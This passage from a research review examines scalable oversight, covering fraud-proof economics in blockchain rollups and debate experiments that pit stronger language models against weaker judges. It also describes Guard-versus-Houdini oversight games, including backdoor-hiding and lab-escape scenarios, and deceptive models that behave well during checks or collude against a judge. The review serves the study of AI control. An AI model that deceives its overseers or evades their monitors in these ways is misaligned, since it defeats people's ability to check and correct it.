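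Because two companies do the work, training the 1-billion-parameter model on the A100 costs about 3.3 times as much as a single ordinary run, and on the T4 about 9.5 times as much. RepOps supports only 32-bit arithmetic on a single GPU, whereas developers train large models on many GPUs, often with less precise numbers.

A cryptographic proof would not need a second trainer, but Arun and colleagues estimate that producing one takes at least 10,000 times as much computation as running the program. They cite work from 2024 on networks with 125 million parameters, where it took over a minute to prove one run of the model and about 15 minutes to prove one training step. At that rate, proving 8,000 steps would take about 83 days.

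Verde can establish that a company trained a network as instructed, or that an answer came from a certain model, but not that the answer is true. If a deceptive model's output falsely assures the engineer that the rewritten program is safe, two honest servers running that model will produce the same false answer, and the referee will have no disagreement to settle. The honest trainer must also repeat the whole training run, so Verde doesn't help someone who has a hundredth of the developer's compute.

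### An attacker with many accounts

Blockchains use refereed delegation on a large scale. Ethereum, a public blockchain, is slow and expensive because every participating computer repeats every computation. An *optimistic rollup* does the computation elsewhere and posts only the result to Ethereum. Other people then have about a week to object. If someone objects, a program on Ethereum acts as the referee, and the rollup's users can't withdraw their money to Ethereum until the dispute is over.

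The honest party can usually run the computation without trouble, but it may lack the resources to dispute many false results. Anyone can open any number of accounts and post a different false result from each one. The honest party has to pay Ethereum's fees for every move, put down deposits called *bonds*, and keep up with the computing. It gets its money back if it wins, but it may run out before then. *BoLD*, by Alvarez, Arneson and colleagues (2024) at Offchain Labs, the company behind the Arbitrum rollup, calls this a *resource exhaustion attack*.

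Nehab and Teixeira (2022) explain in *Permissionless Refereed Tournaments* why the 2013 method handles many false claims poorly. The honest party's work grows in proportion to the number of false claims if it disputes them all at once, and the delay grows in the same way if it disputes them one at a time.

An attacker can do harm merely by delaying the verdict. In Arbitrum's original system, each party could take part in only one dispute at a time. Alvarez and colleagues describe an attacker who posts one false result and has 49 accomplices support the correct one. The accomplices lose to the attacker one after another, each as slowly as the rules allow, before any honest party gets a turn. With 50 deposits, the attacker can delay the verdict for about 100 weeks. Arbitrum therefore allowed only a short list of approved parties to take part in disputes.

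The accomplices can lose on purpose because the original system requires them to commit only to the final result. Capretto, Ceresa and colleagues (2025) note in *A Secure Sequencer and Data Availability Committee for Rollups* that winning such a dispute doesn't show that the winner was right. In BoLD, Arbitrum's newer system, parties must commit to the whole history. Anyone who commits to the true history can then make only true moves, whoever they are. Honest parties can therefore share one claim and take over from each other without trusting each other, so the total they can all spend is what matters.

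### What the honest party must be able to spend

*Dave* (Nehab, Coutinho de Paula and Teixeira, 2024) presents a competing system from Cartesi and compares several systems. According to the paper, the system used by Optimism, another rollup, requires the honest party to have at least 51% of what the attacker is willing to lose, while BoLD requires at least 13.4%. Its authors conclude that an attacker with 6.5 times the honest party's funds can defeat BoLD.

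These numbers don't fit together. If the honest party needed 13.4% of the attacker's spending, the attacker would have to be about 7.5 times richer. According to Arbitrum's documentation, defending against every $6.46 of attack takes $1, which is 15.5% of the attacker's spending. The 13.4% is probably the honest party's share of what both sides spend, since 1/(1 + 6.46) is 13.4%. The comparison in the *Dave* paper supports this, with the honest party spending 461,539 ether (Ethereum's currency) against an attack of 3 million, or 15.4%.

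The 51% for Optimism probably has the same origin. If so, the honest party needs slightly more than the attacker spends. In Optimism's *Bond Incentives*, the opening bond is 0.08 ether and each further move costs 9.493% more than the one before. Answering a false claim therefore costs about 9.5% more than making it, and Optimism's standard honest program answers new false claims as they appear. *The Dave Fraud-Proof Algorithm*, a later post by Dave's developers, also says that defeating a million-ether attack would take a million ether.

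Optimism deliberately keeps bonds low. Its *Incentivizing Honesty and Participation in the OP Stack's Fault Proof System* argues that low bonds let more honest people afford to take part. Base, another of the largest rollups, gives the same bond formula in its *Bond Incentives*.

BoLD makes false claims expensive by requiring bonds of 3,600, 555 and 79 ether at the three levels through which it narrows down a dispute. An attacker who posts 3,600 ether on a false result can force the honest side to post 555 at the next level without posting anything more there, a ratio of about 6.5 to 1. Arbitrum calculates that raising the ratio to 1,000 to 1 would require a bond of a million ether, worth $2.56 billion at the time. BoLD has been running on Arbitrum's two main rollups since February 2025.

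These ratios assume that the attacker can keep the honest party's moves off Ethereum for only a limited time. The attacker might also spend money to block those moves. *Economic Censorship Games in Fraud Proofs* estimates that in a BoLD dispute with up to 60 honest moves, the honest party would need at least $12 million to withstand an attacker with $10 billion.

### Slower growth than the attacker's spending

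Dave uses a tournament, so the honest party doesn't have to fight every false claim itself. In each round, the referee sorts the remaining claims into groups of, say, four, and matches each claim against the other three in its group. At most one claim per group gets through without a loss. Most of the attacker's claims are therefore matched against one another, and the honest party never has more than three matches at once.

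The attacker can make the honest party miss a deadline by blocking its messages, so Dave doesn't eliminate a claim after one loss. Each loss forced this way takes at least eight hours of blocking, and the design assumes the attacker can block messages for no more than a week in total. Dave eliminates a claim after 21 losses, because 21 times eight hours is a week.

If an attacker posts about a million false claims with a bond of 3 ether each and loses them all, it forfeits about 3 million ether. Nehab and colleagues calculate that the honest party in this case needs about 7 ether for fees and 3 for its own bond. Sixteen times as many claims would lengthen the tournament only from 67 rounds to 71.

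The drawback is delay. Shoup, arguing from the BoLD side, replies in *Fraud Proof Protocols* that a single false claim with a 3-ether bond can delay withdrawals by an extra 1.75 days. If everyone wanted to withdraw at once, the lost interest would be around 200 ether. Shoup later estimated that at the average rate of withdrawals, the loss would be only about 1.4 ether, less than the bond.

Shoup also objects to comparing Dave with the version of BoLD in use, because Dave relies on a cryptographic proof to settle the last step. BoLD could do the same and play the whole dispute at one level. Let *T* be the attacker's budget, *B* the bond and *P* the cost of defeating one false claim. The attacker can post *T*/*B* claims, so the honest party needs at most

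(*T*/*B*) × *P* + *B*.

A larger bond means fewer false claims but ties up more of the honest party's money. The honest party needs the least money in total, 2√(*TP*), when the bond is *B* = √(*TP*). If the attacker's budget quadruples, that total only doubles.

In another of Shoup's designs, the honest party stops playing after about ten false claims and produces one cryptographic proof of the whole result, which keeps its costs below a fixed limit however many claims follow. The table compares the systems under an attack of 3 million ether. The figures for Optimism, Dave and the current BoLD come from Dave's developers, and those for the other two come from Shoup.

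| System | How the honest party's needs grow | Ether needed | Length of the dispute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimism | In proportion to *T* | about 3,000,000 | 1 week |
| BoLD, as in use | In proportion to *T* | about 465,000 | 1 week |
| BoLD with one level | With √*T* | about 4,000 | 1 week |
| Dave | With log *T* | about 10 | 5 weeks |
| One proof of the whole result | Fixed limit | less than 2 | 1 week |

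The last design works because the computation to be proved is small. Shoup estimates that proving an hour of Arbitrum's results costs less than one ether. Proving a neural network's output at 10,000 times the cost of running the model might use up the honest party's budget at once.

Some newer rollups require a separate proof against each false claim. Coutinho and Teixeira (2025), two of Dave's developers, argue in *The Interactive Fraud Proof Straw Man* that the honest party's work then grows in proportion to the attacker's until the honest party is proving everything. The system still rejects false results, but it slows down. If the only honest party has a hundredth of the capacity needed to prove everything, the rollup runs at a hundredth of its normal speed for as long as the attack lasts.

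*BATTLE for Bitcoin* (2025) addresses the shortage of ready money by giving the winner of each match part of the loser's bond in time to pay for the next round. An honest party can therefore start with a fixed amount of money regardless of the number of opponents, and the number of rounds grows only logarithmically with that number.

All of this assumes that the software works as its designers intended. Optimism's *Disclosing two fault proof system vulnerabilities* reports bugs of a kind that could lead the referee to the wrong verdict. Offchain Labs' *Security Disclosure* describes flaws in the timers of Optimism's original design, which Optimism has since changed. Optimism also delays paying out bonds so that the owner of its contracts can step in after an error. Capretto and colleagues designed disputes about a few fixed procedures and proved in Lean that honest players always win them.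 As far as they knew, nobody had produced such a proof for the disputes about arbitrary programs that optimistic rollups use.

### Choosing the better of two models

In *Refereed Learning*, Canetti, Linder and Wagaman (2026) study how a client can find out which of two finished models is more accurate. Two provers advise the client, and one of them is honest. In their example, the models predict how proteins interact, and checking a single prediction requires an expensive laboratory experiment.

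The client picks test cases at random and asks both provers what each model predicts and what the right answer is. If the provers disagree about anything, the client checks one disputed item itself. For everything else, it uses the answers of the prover who told the truth about that item. The client therefore needs to run only one experiment, though the provers may have to run many more.

This becomes harder when both models are almost always right. If they differ on one protein in a billion, a random sample will probably contain no case that separates them. The client then needs a random sample of the cases on which the models disagree, but it can't find those cases itself. Canetti and colleagues designed a protocol in which the two provers supply this sample and the client can be sure that the liar hasn't skewed it. Using a number of cases proportional to 1 + 1/ε², the client will, with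 high probability, choose a model whose error rate is at most 1 + ε times that of the better one. The basic version weights every possible input equally and counts each answer as either right or wrong.

The client does little work, but the honest prover may have to do an enormous amount. If the prover knows nothing about the models beforehand, it may have to try nearly every possible input, and there are about 10¹⁵ possible 50-bit inputs. Inspecting the models' code doesn't remove the problem in general, assuming certain standard logic problems take exponential time. A weak honest prover can therefore use this protocol only if it already knows something useful about the models or the client also accepts a small fixed error.

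### False claims from an AI system

The theorems on doubly-efficient debate limit the compute an honest debater needs for one debate, but not the number of debates. Suppose the strong model in the engineer's story has 1,000 units of compute and the trusted small model has 10. If the strong model can write a plausible false claim with one unit and the small model needs one unit to refute it, the small model will run out after ten claims. To refute every claim the strong model can make, it would need to refute each one with a hundredth of the compute used to make it. BoLD's ratio of 6.46 to 1 would fall far short of that.

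The engineer has some advantages over a blockchain. Ethereum can't detect whether a thousand accounts belong to one person, so it has to make each claim expensive. The engineer knows which model wrote the code and can limit how many claims it makes, or reject the whole rewrite after finding one deliberate falsehood. The engineer can also refuse any change that nobody has had time to check. As with the slowed-down rollup, this keeps false claims out but lets the adversary block useful work.

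Dave's tournament would be harder to adapt because it relies on all the claims being rival results of one computation, each with a complete, unchangeable history that anyone can defend. An AI system's arguments about whether a design will cause trouble later have no such history, so if the engineer let several of these arguments compete, a copy of the strong model could argue for the truth and lose on purpose.

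Base's *Fault Proof* describes checking a disputed program as "reproducing the exact same computation". Nobody can do that with a person's judgement. If two accounts of the rewrite first differ over whether an error message is clear, both parties may be honest. The engineer could replace the person with a particular model, fix its weights and random numbers, and run it with RepOps, so that everyone gets the same answer. The referee could then determine which answer the model gave, but users might still find the message confusing.

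## Contests between stronger and weaker language models

When debaters argue in ordinary language, a referee cannot recompute the argument, so only experiments can show how an honest debater fares against a stronger opponent. Researchers have run many debates between language models, but rarely with one debater much stronger than the other.

### Debates about a hidden story

Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, used questions about science-fiction stories of roughly 5,000 words. Each question came with the right answer and a tempting wrong one. Only the debaters could read the story, so the judge had less information than they did, as in the experiment with handwritten digits. The judge could otherwise be as capable as the debaters, and in many of the tests both debaters and the judge were OpenAI's GPT-4-Turbo.

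Each debater defended its assigned answer for three rounds of up to 150 words each. The debaters could quote the story, and a program marked every quotation that matched the text exactly. Khan and colleagues compared debate with *consultancy*, in which a single model argues for one answer while the judge asks it questions. The consultant defends the wrong answer half the time.

| Judge | No help | Consultancy | Debate |
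|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | 48% | 54% | 76% |
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% |

A language model that could read the story chose the right answer 92.5% of the time, so debate recovered more than half of the accuracy the judge lost by not seeing the story.

Much of the judge's accuracy came from the checked quotations. Accuracy fell when the debaters could only argue, and when they could only quote, it rose above the level for quotations and arguments together. Khan and colleagues point out that without verified quotations, a dishonest debater could invent a story in which its answer was right, and the judge would have no way to tell.

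### Buying persuasiveness with compute

To produce debaters of different strengths, the researchers used *best-of-N sampling*. The debater writes N versions of its next argument, a second model estimates how likely each is to win over the judge, and the debater uses the one rated most likely. Like the judge, the second model can't read the story, so it selects for persuasiveness without access to the correct answer.

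Best-of-N sampling doesn't require retraining the debater, and the compute needed to write the arguments grows in proportion to N. It is therefore one of the few methods in this literature that let experimenters set the amount of compute directly.

Twenty debaters competed in a tournament, using GPT-4-Turbo, GPT-3.5-Turbo and two versions of Anthropic's Claude. Some debaters used best-of-N, some revised their arguments after reading criticisms from another model, and some did both. In every match, the two debaters argued over 291 questions and then swapped sides, so each defended the right answer half the time. The table shows some of the matches, judged by GPT-4-Turbo, between copies of the same model that used different numbers of samples. The last column gives each win rate as Elo points per doubling of the samples.

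| Model | Samples per argument | Win rate of the debater with more samples | Elo points per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 2 against 1 | 58.3% | 58 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 4 against 1 | 62.1% | 43 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 16 against 1 | 77.4% | 53 |
| Claude 2.1 | 4 against 1 | 59.9% | 35 |
| Claude 2.1 | 16 against 4 | 55.6% | 20 |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 16 against 4 | 53.4% | 12 |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 32 against 8 | 50.9% | 3 |

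Each doubling of the number of samples gained GPT-3.5-Turbo about 50 points, but gained GPT-4-Turbo almost nothing beyond eight samples. Khan and colleagues put the plateau at about 16 samples, and suspect that a different randomness setting in the 32-sample version may be partly responsible. Either way, the benefit of the same multiple of compute can differ greatly between debaters.

A weaker model can narrow the gap with a stronger one by sampling several versions of each argument and using the best. GPT-3.5-Turbo won 42.3% of its debates against Claude 2.1 when it had 16 samples per argument and Claude 2.1 had one. However, GPT-4-Turbo, a stronger model than GPT-3.5-Turbo, picked the best of the 16. GPT-4-Turbo also judged the debates, so the debater had in effect tested each argument on the judge beforehand. When a different model picked the arguments, extra samples raised the judge's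 accuracy less.

### Debaters that improve together

The paper's title comes from a test in which each debater argued against a copy of itself. The more persuasive the debater was, the more often the judge chose the right answer. Debaters were more persuasive when they defended the right answer, and this advantage was larger for stronger debaters.

In consultancy, by contrast, the judge's accuracy fell as the researchers made consultants more persuasive, because selection helped consultants with the wrong answer more than those with the right one. Khan and colleagues suggest that models trained to please people already argue well for correct answers, so most of their room for improvement is in deception. In these experiments, extra compute helped a dishonest model that argued unopposed, but it improved the judge's accuracy when an honest opponent received the same amount.

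Other work finds a similar but sometimes weak pattern. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024) reports that the truth is often easier to argue for and that stronger debaters make the judge only slightly more accurate. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), the judge was 4 percentage points more accurate with debaters trained to win than with untrained ones, while more skilled consultants made no difference to accuracy.

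*AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025) used subjective questions, so it counted a model as lying when it argued against its own earlier opinion. Models persuaded the judge more often when they argued for what they believed, which the paper takes as evidence that lying is harder than refuting a lie. But in pairwise comparisons, arguments against the model's beliefs tended to get higher marks for quality. One explanation in the paper is that lying takes more effort and produces longer, more elaborate stories.

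### When the stronger debater defends the wrong answer

An honest debater with less compute than its adversary can't count on both sides improving together. Khan and colleagues' tournament also provides evidence about this case, although they didn't design it to. It paired debaters with similar records, so most matches were fairly close. One side won more than 70% of the debates in only five of the 40 matches.

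The published table of results gives each debater's win rate averaged over the two sides, which is enough to work out a minimum for how often the stronger debater won when defending the wrong answer. If it won a share *w* of all its debates, it must have won at least 2*w* − 1 of those in which it defended the wrong answer, because it can't have won more than 100% of those in which it defended the right one. For example, a debater that won 81.9% overall won at least 63.8% when defending the wrong answer.

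| Stronger debater | Weaker debater | Stronger debater's win rate | Minimum when it defends the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 2.1, best of 16 criticisms | GPT-3.5-Turbo, 1 sample | 86.5% | 73.0% |
| GPT-4-Turbo, 4 samples and 8 criticisms | GPT-3.5-Turbo, 2 samples | 82.9% | 65.8% |
| GPT-4-Turbo, 32 samples | GPT-3.5-Turbo, 8 samples | 81.9% | 63.8% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo, 16 samples | GPT-3.5-Turbo, 1 sample | 77.4% | 54.8% |
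| Claude 2.1, 4 samples and 8 criticisms | GPT-3.5-Turbo, 16 samples | 72.5% | 45.0% |

In the first four matches, the weaker debater lost most of the debates in which it told the truth. The match between two copies of GPT-3.5-Turbo comes closest to a pure compute gap. The copy with 16 times as many samples won at least 54.8% of the debates in which it lied, and more if it lost even a few of those in which it was honest.

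A rough calculation gives a similar answer. When two copies of GPT-4-Turbo debated with 16 samples, the judge was right 76% of the time, which implies that defending the truth is worth about 200 Elo points. The truth was worth less to weaker debaters. Giving GPT-3.5-Turbo sixteen times as many samples raised its rating by about 214 points, enough to cancel a 200-point advantage.

The minimums depend on the judge. When Khan and colleagues gave the transcripts to two other judges, the five minimums were 57%, 51%, 49%, 46% and 29% with Claude 2.1, and none was above 42% with GPT-3.5-Turbo. A low minimum shows only that the averages are consistent with the honest debater having won. The highest figures come from the judge whose preferences had guided the selection of arguments, so a liar with plenty of compute may gain most when it can test its arguments on a copy of the judge.

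The human trials suggest why a weak honest debater loses. Human judges chose the wrong answer in 12% of the debates. In two thirds of those cases, the honest debater had chosen poor quotations, often missing a passage that would have settled the question. In about a quarter, it hadn't properly answered its opponent. Even a careful judge can't make up for a decisive passage that never appears in the transcript. Human judges were also less accurate when weaker models replaced GPT-4-Turbo on both sides.

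The experiments may overstate the honest side's advantage. The models' training had encouraged honesty, and they sometimes conceded when they had to defend a wrong answer. The researchers rewrote the models' instructions to make concessions rarer, and chose questions about stories partly because they leave more room to argue for a wrong answer. They say it is unclear whether debate would work with genuinely deceptive models.

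### The missing experiment

A direct test would have a weaker model argue for the true answer and a stronger model argue for the false one, and measure how often the judge picks the true answer as the gap between the models grows. Few published experiments come close to this. Most use the same model on both sides and vary the judge. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) used Claude Opus 4.5 for both debaters in every debate in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, one model both proposes the answer and criticises it.

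An older study also mixed strong and weak models, but without a judge or an assigned liar. *Examining Inter-Consistency of Large Language Models Collaboration* (2023) had models discuss questions on which they disagreed and counted how often each one conceded. The stronger model usually held its position, which is harmless when it is right, as it usually was. On a set of questions about everyday physical reasoning, GPT-4 alone scored 95.2%, ChatGPT alone scored 80.7%, and the two together scored 92.7%. But a model that rarely concedes to a weaker one would be just as hard to persuade if it were lying.

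*Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* (2026) provides more encouraging evidence. It tested whether a model that can't answer a question can still recognise a bad answer to it. GPT-5.4, a much stronger model than the eight under test, provided the reference judgments. By its judgment, the eight models answered between 16% and 99% of questions correctly, but even the worst at answering were decent critics, as GPT-5.4 agreed with between 88% and 96% of the models' verdicts on answers.

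This may not be true of hidden flaws, though an engineer with only a small trusted model would want it to be. An error that a model makes by accident may be much easier to spot than one that a stronger model chooses because it is hard to spot and then defends against every objection. Agreement with GPT-5.4 also can't reveal errors that GPT-5.4 misses.

### Oversight as a rated game

Engels and colleagues studied the capability gap directly, using four games between an overseer, which they call the Guard, and an adversary that tries to escape oversight, which they call Houdini. Up to 14 language models played both roles, so the results include weak overseers against strong adversaries, strong overseers against weak ones, and more evenly matched pairs.

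Every model gets two ratings in each game, one as overseer and one as adversary, because a model might be good at catching liars and bad at lying. If the overseer's rating is *E*_G and the adversary's is *E*_H, the overseer wins with probability

*p* = 1 / (1 + 10^((*E*_H − *E*_G)/400)).

If the overseer and the adversary have equal ratings, the overseer has a 50% chance of winning. This falls to 36% if the adversary is 100 points ahead and 24% if it is 200 points ahead. The researchers choose the ratings that best match the observed win rates.

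They then ask how a model's rating in a game depends on its general ability, for which they use its rating on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers and vote for the better one. They expect three stages. A model below some level *g*₁ can't play the game at all, so small differences in ability don't matter. Above that level its play improves steadily. Beyond a second level *g*₂ it already plays as well as anyone can. If *g* is general ability, the rating in the game is

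- *E*₁ when *g* is at most *g*₁,
- *E*₁ + α(*g* − *g*₁) when *g* is between *g*₁ and *g*₂,
- *E*₂ when *g* is at least *g*₂.

The slope α measures how much performance in the game changes with general ability. If α is 0.5, a model that gains 100 points on Chatbot Arena gains 50 in the game.

Engels and colleagues checked the three stages on a simple game with 21 tokens. Two players take turns removing one to four tokens, and whoever takes the last one wins. A player who always leaves a multiple of five can't lose, so skill has a clear upper limit. The models wrote programs to play the game, and their ratings stayed flat, rose and then flattened again as expected, apart from some irregularities among the weaker models. For the oversight games, the researchers used a simpler line where they saw no flat stretch in the data.

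### Mafia

In the party game Mafia, five villagers try to find the one player who is secretly working against them. The villagers act as the overseer and the Mafia player acts as the adversary. Each night the Mafia player eliminates one villager. Each day the survivors talk in three phases, speaking once per phase in random order, and then vote to eliminate a suspect. The villagers win if they vote out the Mafia player, and the Mafia player wins once only one villager is left.

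The models played with some cunning. In one game a villager described how she would behave if she were the Mafia player, said she was behaving exactly that way, and challenged another player to say what she would do differently. The other player, who was the Mafia player, replied that any answer would make her look more suspicious.

Ratings in both roles rose roughly linearly with general ability, but the villagers' ratings rose faster. When the overseer and adversary improve by the same amount, the overseer does better against the adversary than before. This doesn't help an overseer that stays the same while the adversary improves.

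Earlier studies of similar games were less favourable to the overseer. *WOLF* (2025) reviews several. In one, GPT-4 lied convincingly as an impostor, but the models were poor at detecting impostors. In another, GPT-4 could play its part in a spaceship version of the game but seldom recognised a lie. These results are compatible with the later ones, since models can start out much worse at detecting lies than at telling them and still improve faster at detecting them.

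### Debate with judges of different strength

For their debate game, Engels and colleagues took 20 questions from each of four collections. TruthfulQA tests common misconceptions, PrOntoQA tests logical deduction, BoolQ has yes-or-no questions about passages, and QuALITY is the set of story questions that Khan and colleagues used. Two debaters, Alice and Bob, play the adversary and take opposite sides for three rounds. Alice speaks first, and each debater sees everything said so far. The judge, who plays the overseer, reads the transcript without seeing the passage or story and names a winner.

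On TruthfulQA, better judges were right more often, while better debaters were no harder to judge. The results on QuALITY and PrOntoQA were similar. On BoolQ, ability made little difference in either role.

The flat line for debaters is reassuring only if the honest debater is as capable as the dishonest one. In each game, the same adversary model plays both debaters, so a more capable model strengthens both sides equally, which is why Engels and colleagues expected the line to be flat. Their debate results cover gaps in ability between the judge and the debaters, but not between the two debaters. They also note that advanced debaters might cooperate to deceive the judge, which the game doesn't allow for.

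### Overseeing in stages

A weak overseer that can't check a much stronger model directly might check it in stages. It first checks a model slightly stronger than itself. If the check succeeds, that model becomes trusted and checks a still stronger one, and so on up to the target. Engels and colleagues call this *nested scalable oversight*. It would give the engineer with one small trusted model a way to obtain a strong honest debater, which nobody has at the start.

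Every stage has to succeed, so the chance of overall success is the product of the chances at each stage. Adding stages makes each gap smaller but creates more opportunities to fail.

The trade-off is easiest to see when both slopes are 1, so that a point of general ability is worth a point in either role. Let Δ be the gap in general ability between the first overseer and the target, and *n* the number of equal stages. Let *A* be the advantage of the overseer's role, meaning how far a model's rating as overseer exceeds its rating as adversary. At every stage the adversary is then ahead by Δ/*n* − *A* points, and the formula in the paper becomes

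*P* = (1 + 10^((Δ/*n* − *A*)/400))^(−*n*).

For a gap of 400 points, it gives:

| Number of stages | No role advantage | Role advantage of 400 points |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.1% | 50.0% |
| 2 | 5.8% | 57.7% |
| 3 | 3.2% | 55.7% |
| 4 | 1.7% | 52.0% |

Without a role advantage, dividing the gap into stages lowers the overseer's chance of success. If a 400-point gap is split into two stages, the overseer is 200 points behind in each, so it wins each stage 24% of the time and both 5.8% of the time. With a 400-point role advantage, it is 200 points ahead in each of the two stages, and wins each 76% of the time and both 57.7% of the time. With four stages, it wins each 85% of the time, but all four only about 52% of the time.

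Two stages beat one only if the role advantage is more than about 174 points. Nested oversight can therefore extend an advantage the overseer already has, but can't create one. To succeed 99% of the time across the same 400-point gap, the overseer would need a role advantage of about 1,120 points, even with the best number of stages.

Oversight is harder when such checks recur and a single failure means permanent loss of control, a scenario Engels and colleagues consider. If each check succeeds 99% of the time, the chance of having had no failures drops to about half after 69 checks. In the debate theorems, repetition helps the honest side because a majority of verdicts can correct a wrong one, but in this scenario a later success can't undo an earlier failure.

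The formula also treats a won game as proof that the next model is trustworthy. A correct verdict in one debate is much weaker evidence, because a deceptive model could behave well in every check until it became the overseer. Engels and colleagues acknowledge that errors at different stages may depend on one another, which could make the true figures better or worse than the formula gives.

### Success rates at a 400-point gap

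Engels and colleagues estimate how often oversight would succeed against an adversary 400 points above the first overseer, using the slopes from their own data and the best number of stages. The estimated success rate is 51.7% for Debate, 13.5% for Mafia, 10.0% for a game in which the adversary hides a backdoor in a program, and 9.4% for one in which it tries to escape from a fictional laboratory. Success generally becomes rarer as the gap grows.

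The estimate for Debate is less than two percentage points above the 50% that a judge would get right by tossing a coin, even though Debate looks by far the best. Engels and colleagues point out that the curve for Debate settles at about 50% because of this baseline.

Mafia has a similar floor that the fitted lines miss. The villagers outnumber the Mafia player at every vote, so they can agree to draw lots and eliminate whoever comes up. If the game begins at night, they vote twice, first among five players and then among three. Their chance of winning is

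1/5 + 4/5 × 1/3 ≈ 47%.

If the game begins with a day, the players vote among six and then among four, and villagers who draw lots have a 37.5% chance of winning. With a fair way to draw lots, they would do much better than 13.5% in a single stage, however clever the Mafia player was. As in the debate with random sub-claims, the stronger side can't outthink the weaker one because nobody can predict the draw. A straight line fitted to ratings has no such lower limit, so it can predict that oversight will fail more often than the rules of a game allow.

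### Ratings are not compute

The 400-point figures also lie outside the range of the data. The strongest model tested, ChatGPT-4o, had a Chatbot Arena rating of 1377, and the weakest, a Llama model with 3 billion parameters, had 1103, so no pair was more than 274 points apart. The estimates assume that the lines continue straight beyond that gap. The experiments ran from February to April 2025, and every model in them is now far behind the best. It is unknown whether the same slopes hold for current models. In a game where skill was still rising in early 2025, it may since have reached its ceiling.

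Chatbot Arena measures which models' answers people prefer in conversation. Engels and colleagues accept that this is an imperfect measure of general ability, and suspect that its imperfection caused some of the irregularities in the game with 21 tokens. A model might earn votes by writing pleasantly without being better at finding a lie. The adversaries also deceived only because they were instructed to. The researchers would have preferred to train the models to deceive, but many were proprietary and couldn't be retrained.

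None of these experiments varied compute directly, and the models' ratings follow it only loosely. For the ordinary language models in the list, compute per word grows roughly with the number of parameters. Llama 3 was rated 1207 with 70 billion parameters and 1152 with 8 billion, a difference of only 55 points for almost nine times the compute per word. A later 70-billion-parameter version reached 1255, a gain of 48 points at the same size. Google's Gemma 2, with 9 billion parameters, was level with or slightly above Alibaba's Qwen 2, with 72 billion.

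Best-of-N is closer than ratings to what the engineer needs to know, because experimenters could give the honest debater one sample and the liar 16, then 100, then 1,000, and record the verdicts for each. Khan and colleagues already used separate ratings for debaters defending right and wrong answers, so the method exists. A modern version would also have to vary how long each model reasons before it argues, because a debater can use extra compute to find a better argument as well as to choose among many.

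## Experiments in which only the judge is weaker

Suppose the engineer does have a second copy of the strong model, and it argues against the rewrite in good faith. The debaters are then equally capable, and the remaining question is whether a much weaker judge can tell which of them is right.

### Judges who can't read the text

For *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) recruited 19 people as debaters and judges, most of them from New York University's debate team. In each debate, two debaters read a science-fiction story and defended different answers to a question about it. The judge saw only their arguments and short verified quotations, which on average revealed 3.5% of the story.

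After each round the judge gave a probability for each answer and decided whether to continue. If *p* is the final probability of the correct answer and *t* is the number of extra rounds, the judge's score was

log₂(*p*) − 0.05*t*.

A judge who rates both answers equally likely and stops immediately scores −1. Confident mistakes score much lower, and each extra round lowers the score slightly. The researchers compared debate with consultancy and also tried GPT-4 in place of the human experts.

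| Who argued | Format | Judge's accuracy | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | Debate | 84% | −0.89 |
| People | Consultancy | 74% | −1.24 |
| GPT-4 | Debate | 78% | −1.20 |
| GPT-4 | Consultancy | 80% | −1.16 |

Debate between people was the only format in which judges scored better than −1. Judges did as well with GPT-4 in consultancy as in debate, but mainly because GPT-4 was unconvincing when it argued for the wrong answer. Judges were right 87% of the time in those cases, and 74% of the time when it argued for the right answer. Dishonest human consultants, by contrast, fooled the judge 40% of the time.

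### Judges who can see everything

A debater can help a judge who hasn't read the story by quoting it. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues tested whether debate still helps when the judge has the same information as the debaters. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro played both debaters, and the judges were the same model and three weaker ones. In three of the nine sets of questions, only the debaters could read the passage the questions were about. In the other six, which included mathematics, logic, science and pictures, the judge saw everything the debaters saw. The table compares judging a debate with answering alone. It omits the questions with pictures, which only Gemini 1.5 Pro could judge.

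| Judge | Passage hidden from the judge | Nothing hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | Debate no better | Debate worse |
| GPT-3.5 | Debate better | Debate slightly better |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | Debate better | No clear difference |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Debate better | Debate worse |

When the researchers gave the judges the hidden passage, every judge, even Gemma 7B, did better than it had in debate. So missing the text had limited these judges more than any inability to use it.

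Several of the variations that Kenton and colleagues tried used more compute. Debaters who chose the best of four drafts won more debates, but the judge became no more accurate. Three rounds of debate were no better than one. Judges who reasoned step by step before deciding did no better and often did worse, perhaps because they relied on their own reasoning instead of the debaters' stronger reasoning.

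The researchers also tried *open consultancy*, in which the consultant argues for the answer it chooses. Gemini 1.5 Pro chose the right answer on 71% to 88% of questions, depending on the type of question. Judges believed it about as readily when its choice was wrong as when it was right. When an opponent argued against it, judges caught many more of its wrong choices but also rejected more of its right ones.

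### Code and logic puzzles

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, May 2026) compares debate with open consultancy on 976 programming contest problems and 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, in which the solver works out a rule from a few grids and applies it to a new one. A strong model, the proposer, writes a solution. A second copy of the model, the critic, reads it and says whether it agrees. In debate, both argue for two rounds, and a weaker judge sees the problem and the solution and decides whether the solution is correct. In open consultancy, only the proposer argues.

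Plain accuracy would flatter a judge who accepts everything. If 80 of 100 solutions are correct, that judge is right 80% of the time but never catches an error. The researchers therefore calculated an F1 score for each of the two verdicts, "correct" and "incorrect":

F1 = 2 × hits / (2 × hits + false alarms + misses).

They then averaged the two. The judge who accepts everything gets 89% for "correct" and 0% for "incorrect", for an average of 44%. The last column of the table shows how many percentage points this average changes from open consultancy to debate.

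| Task | Debaters | Judge | Debaters solve alone | Judge solves alone | Gain from debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 73.7% | 65.2% | 14.0 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | 65.2% | 52.0% | −0.2 |
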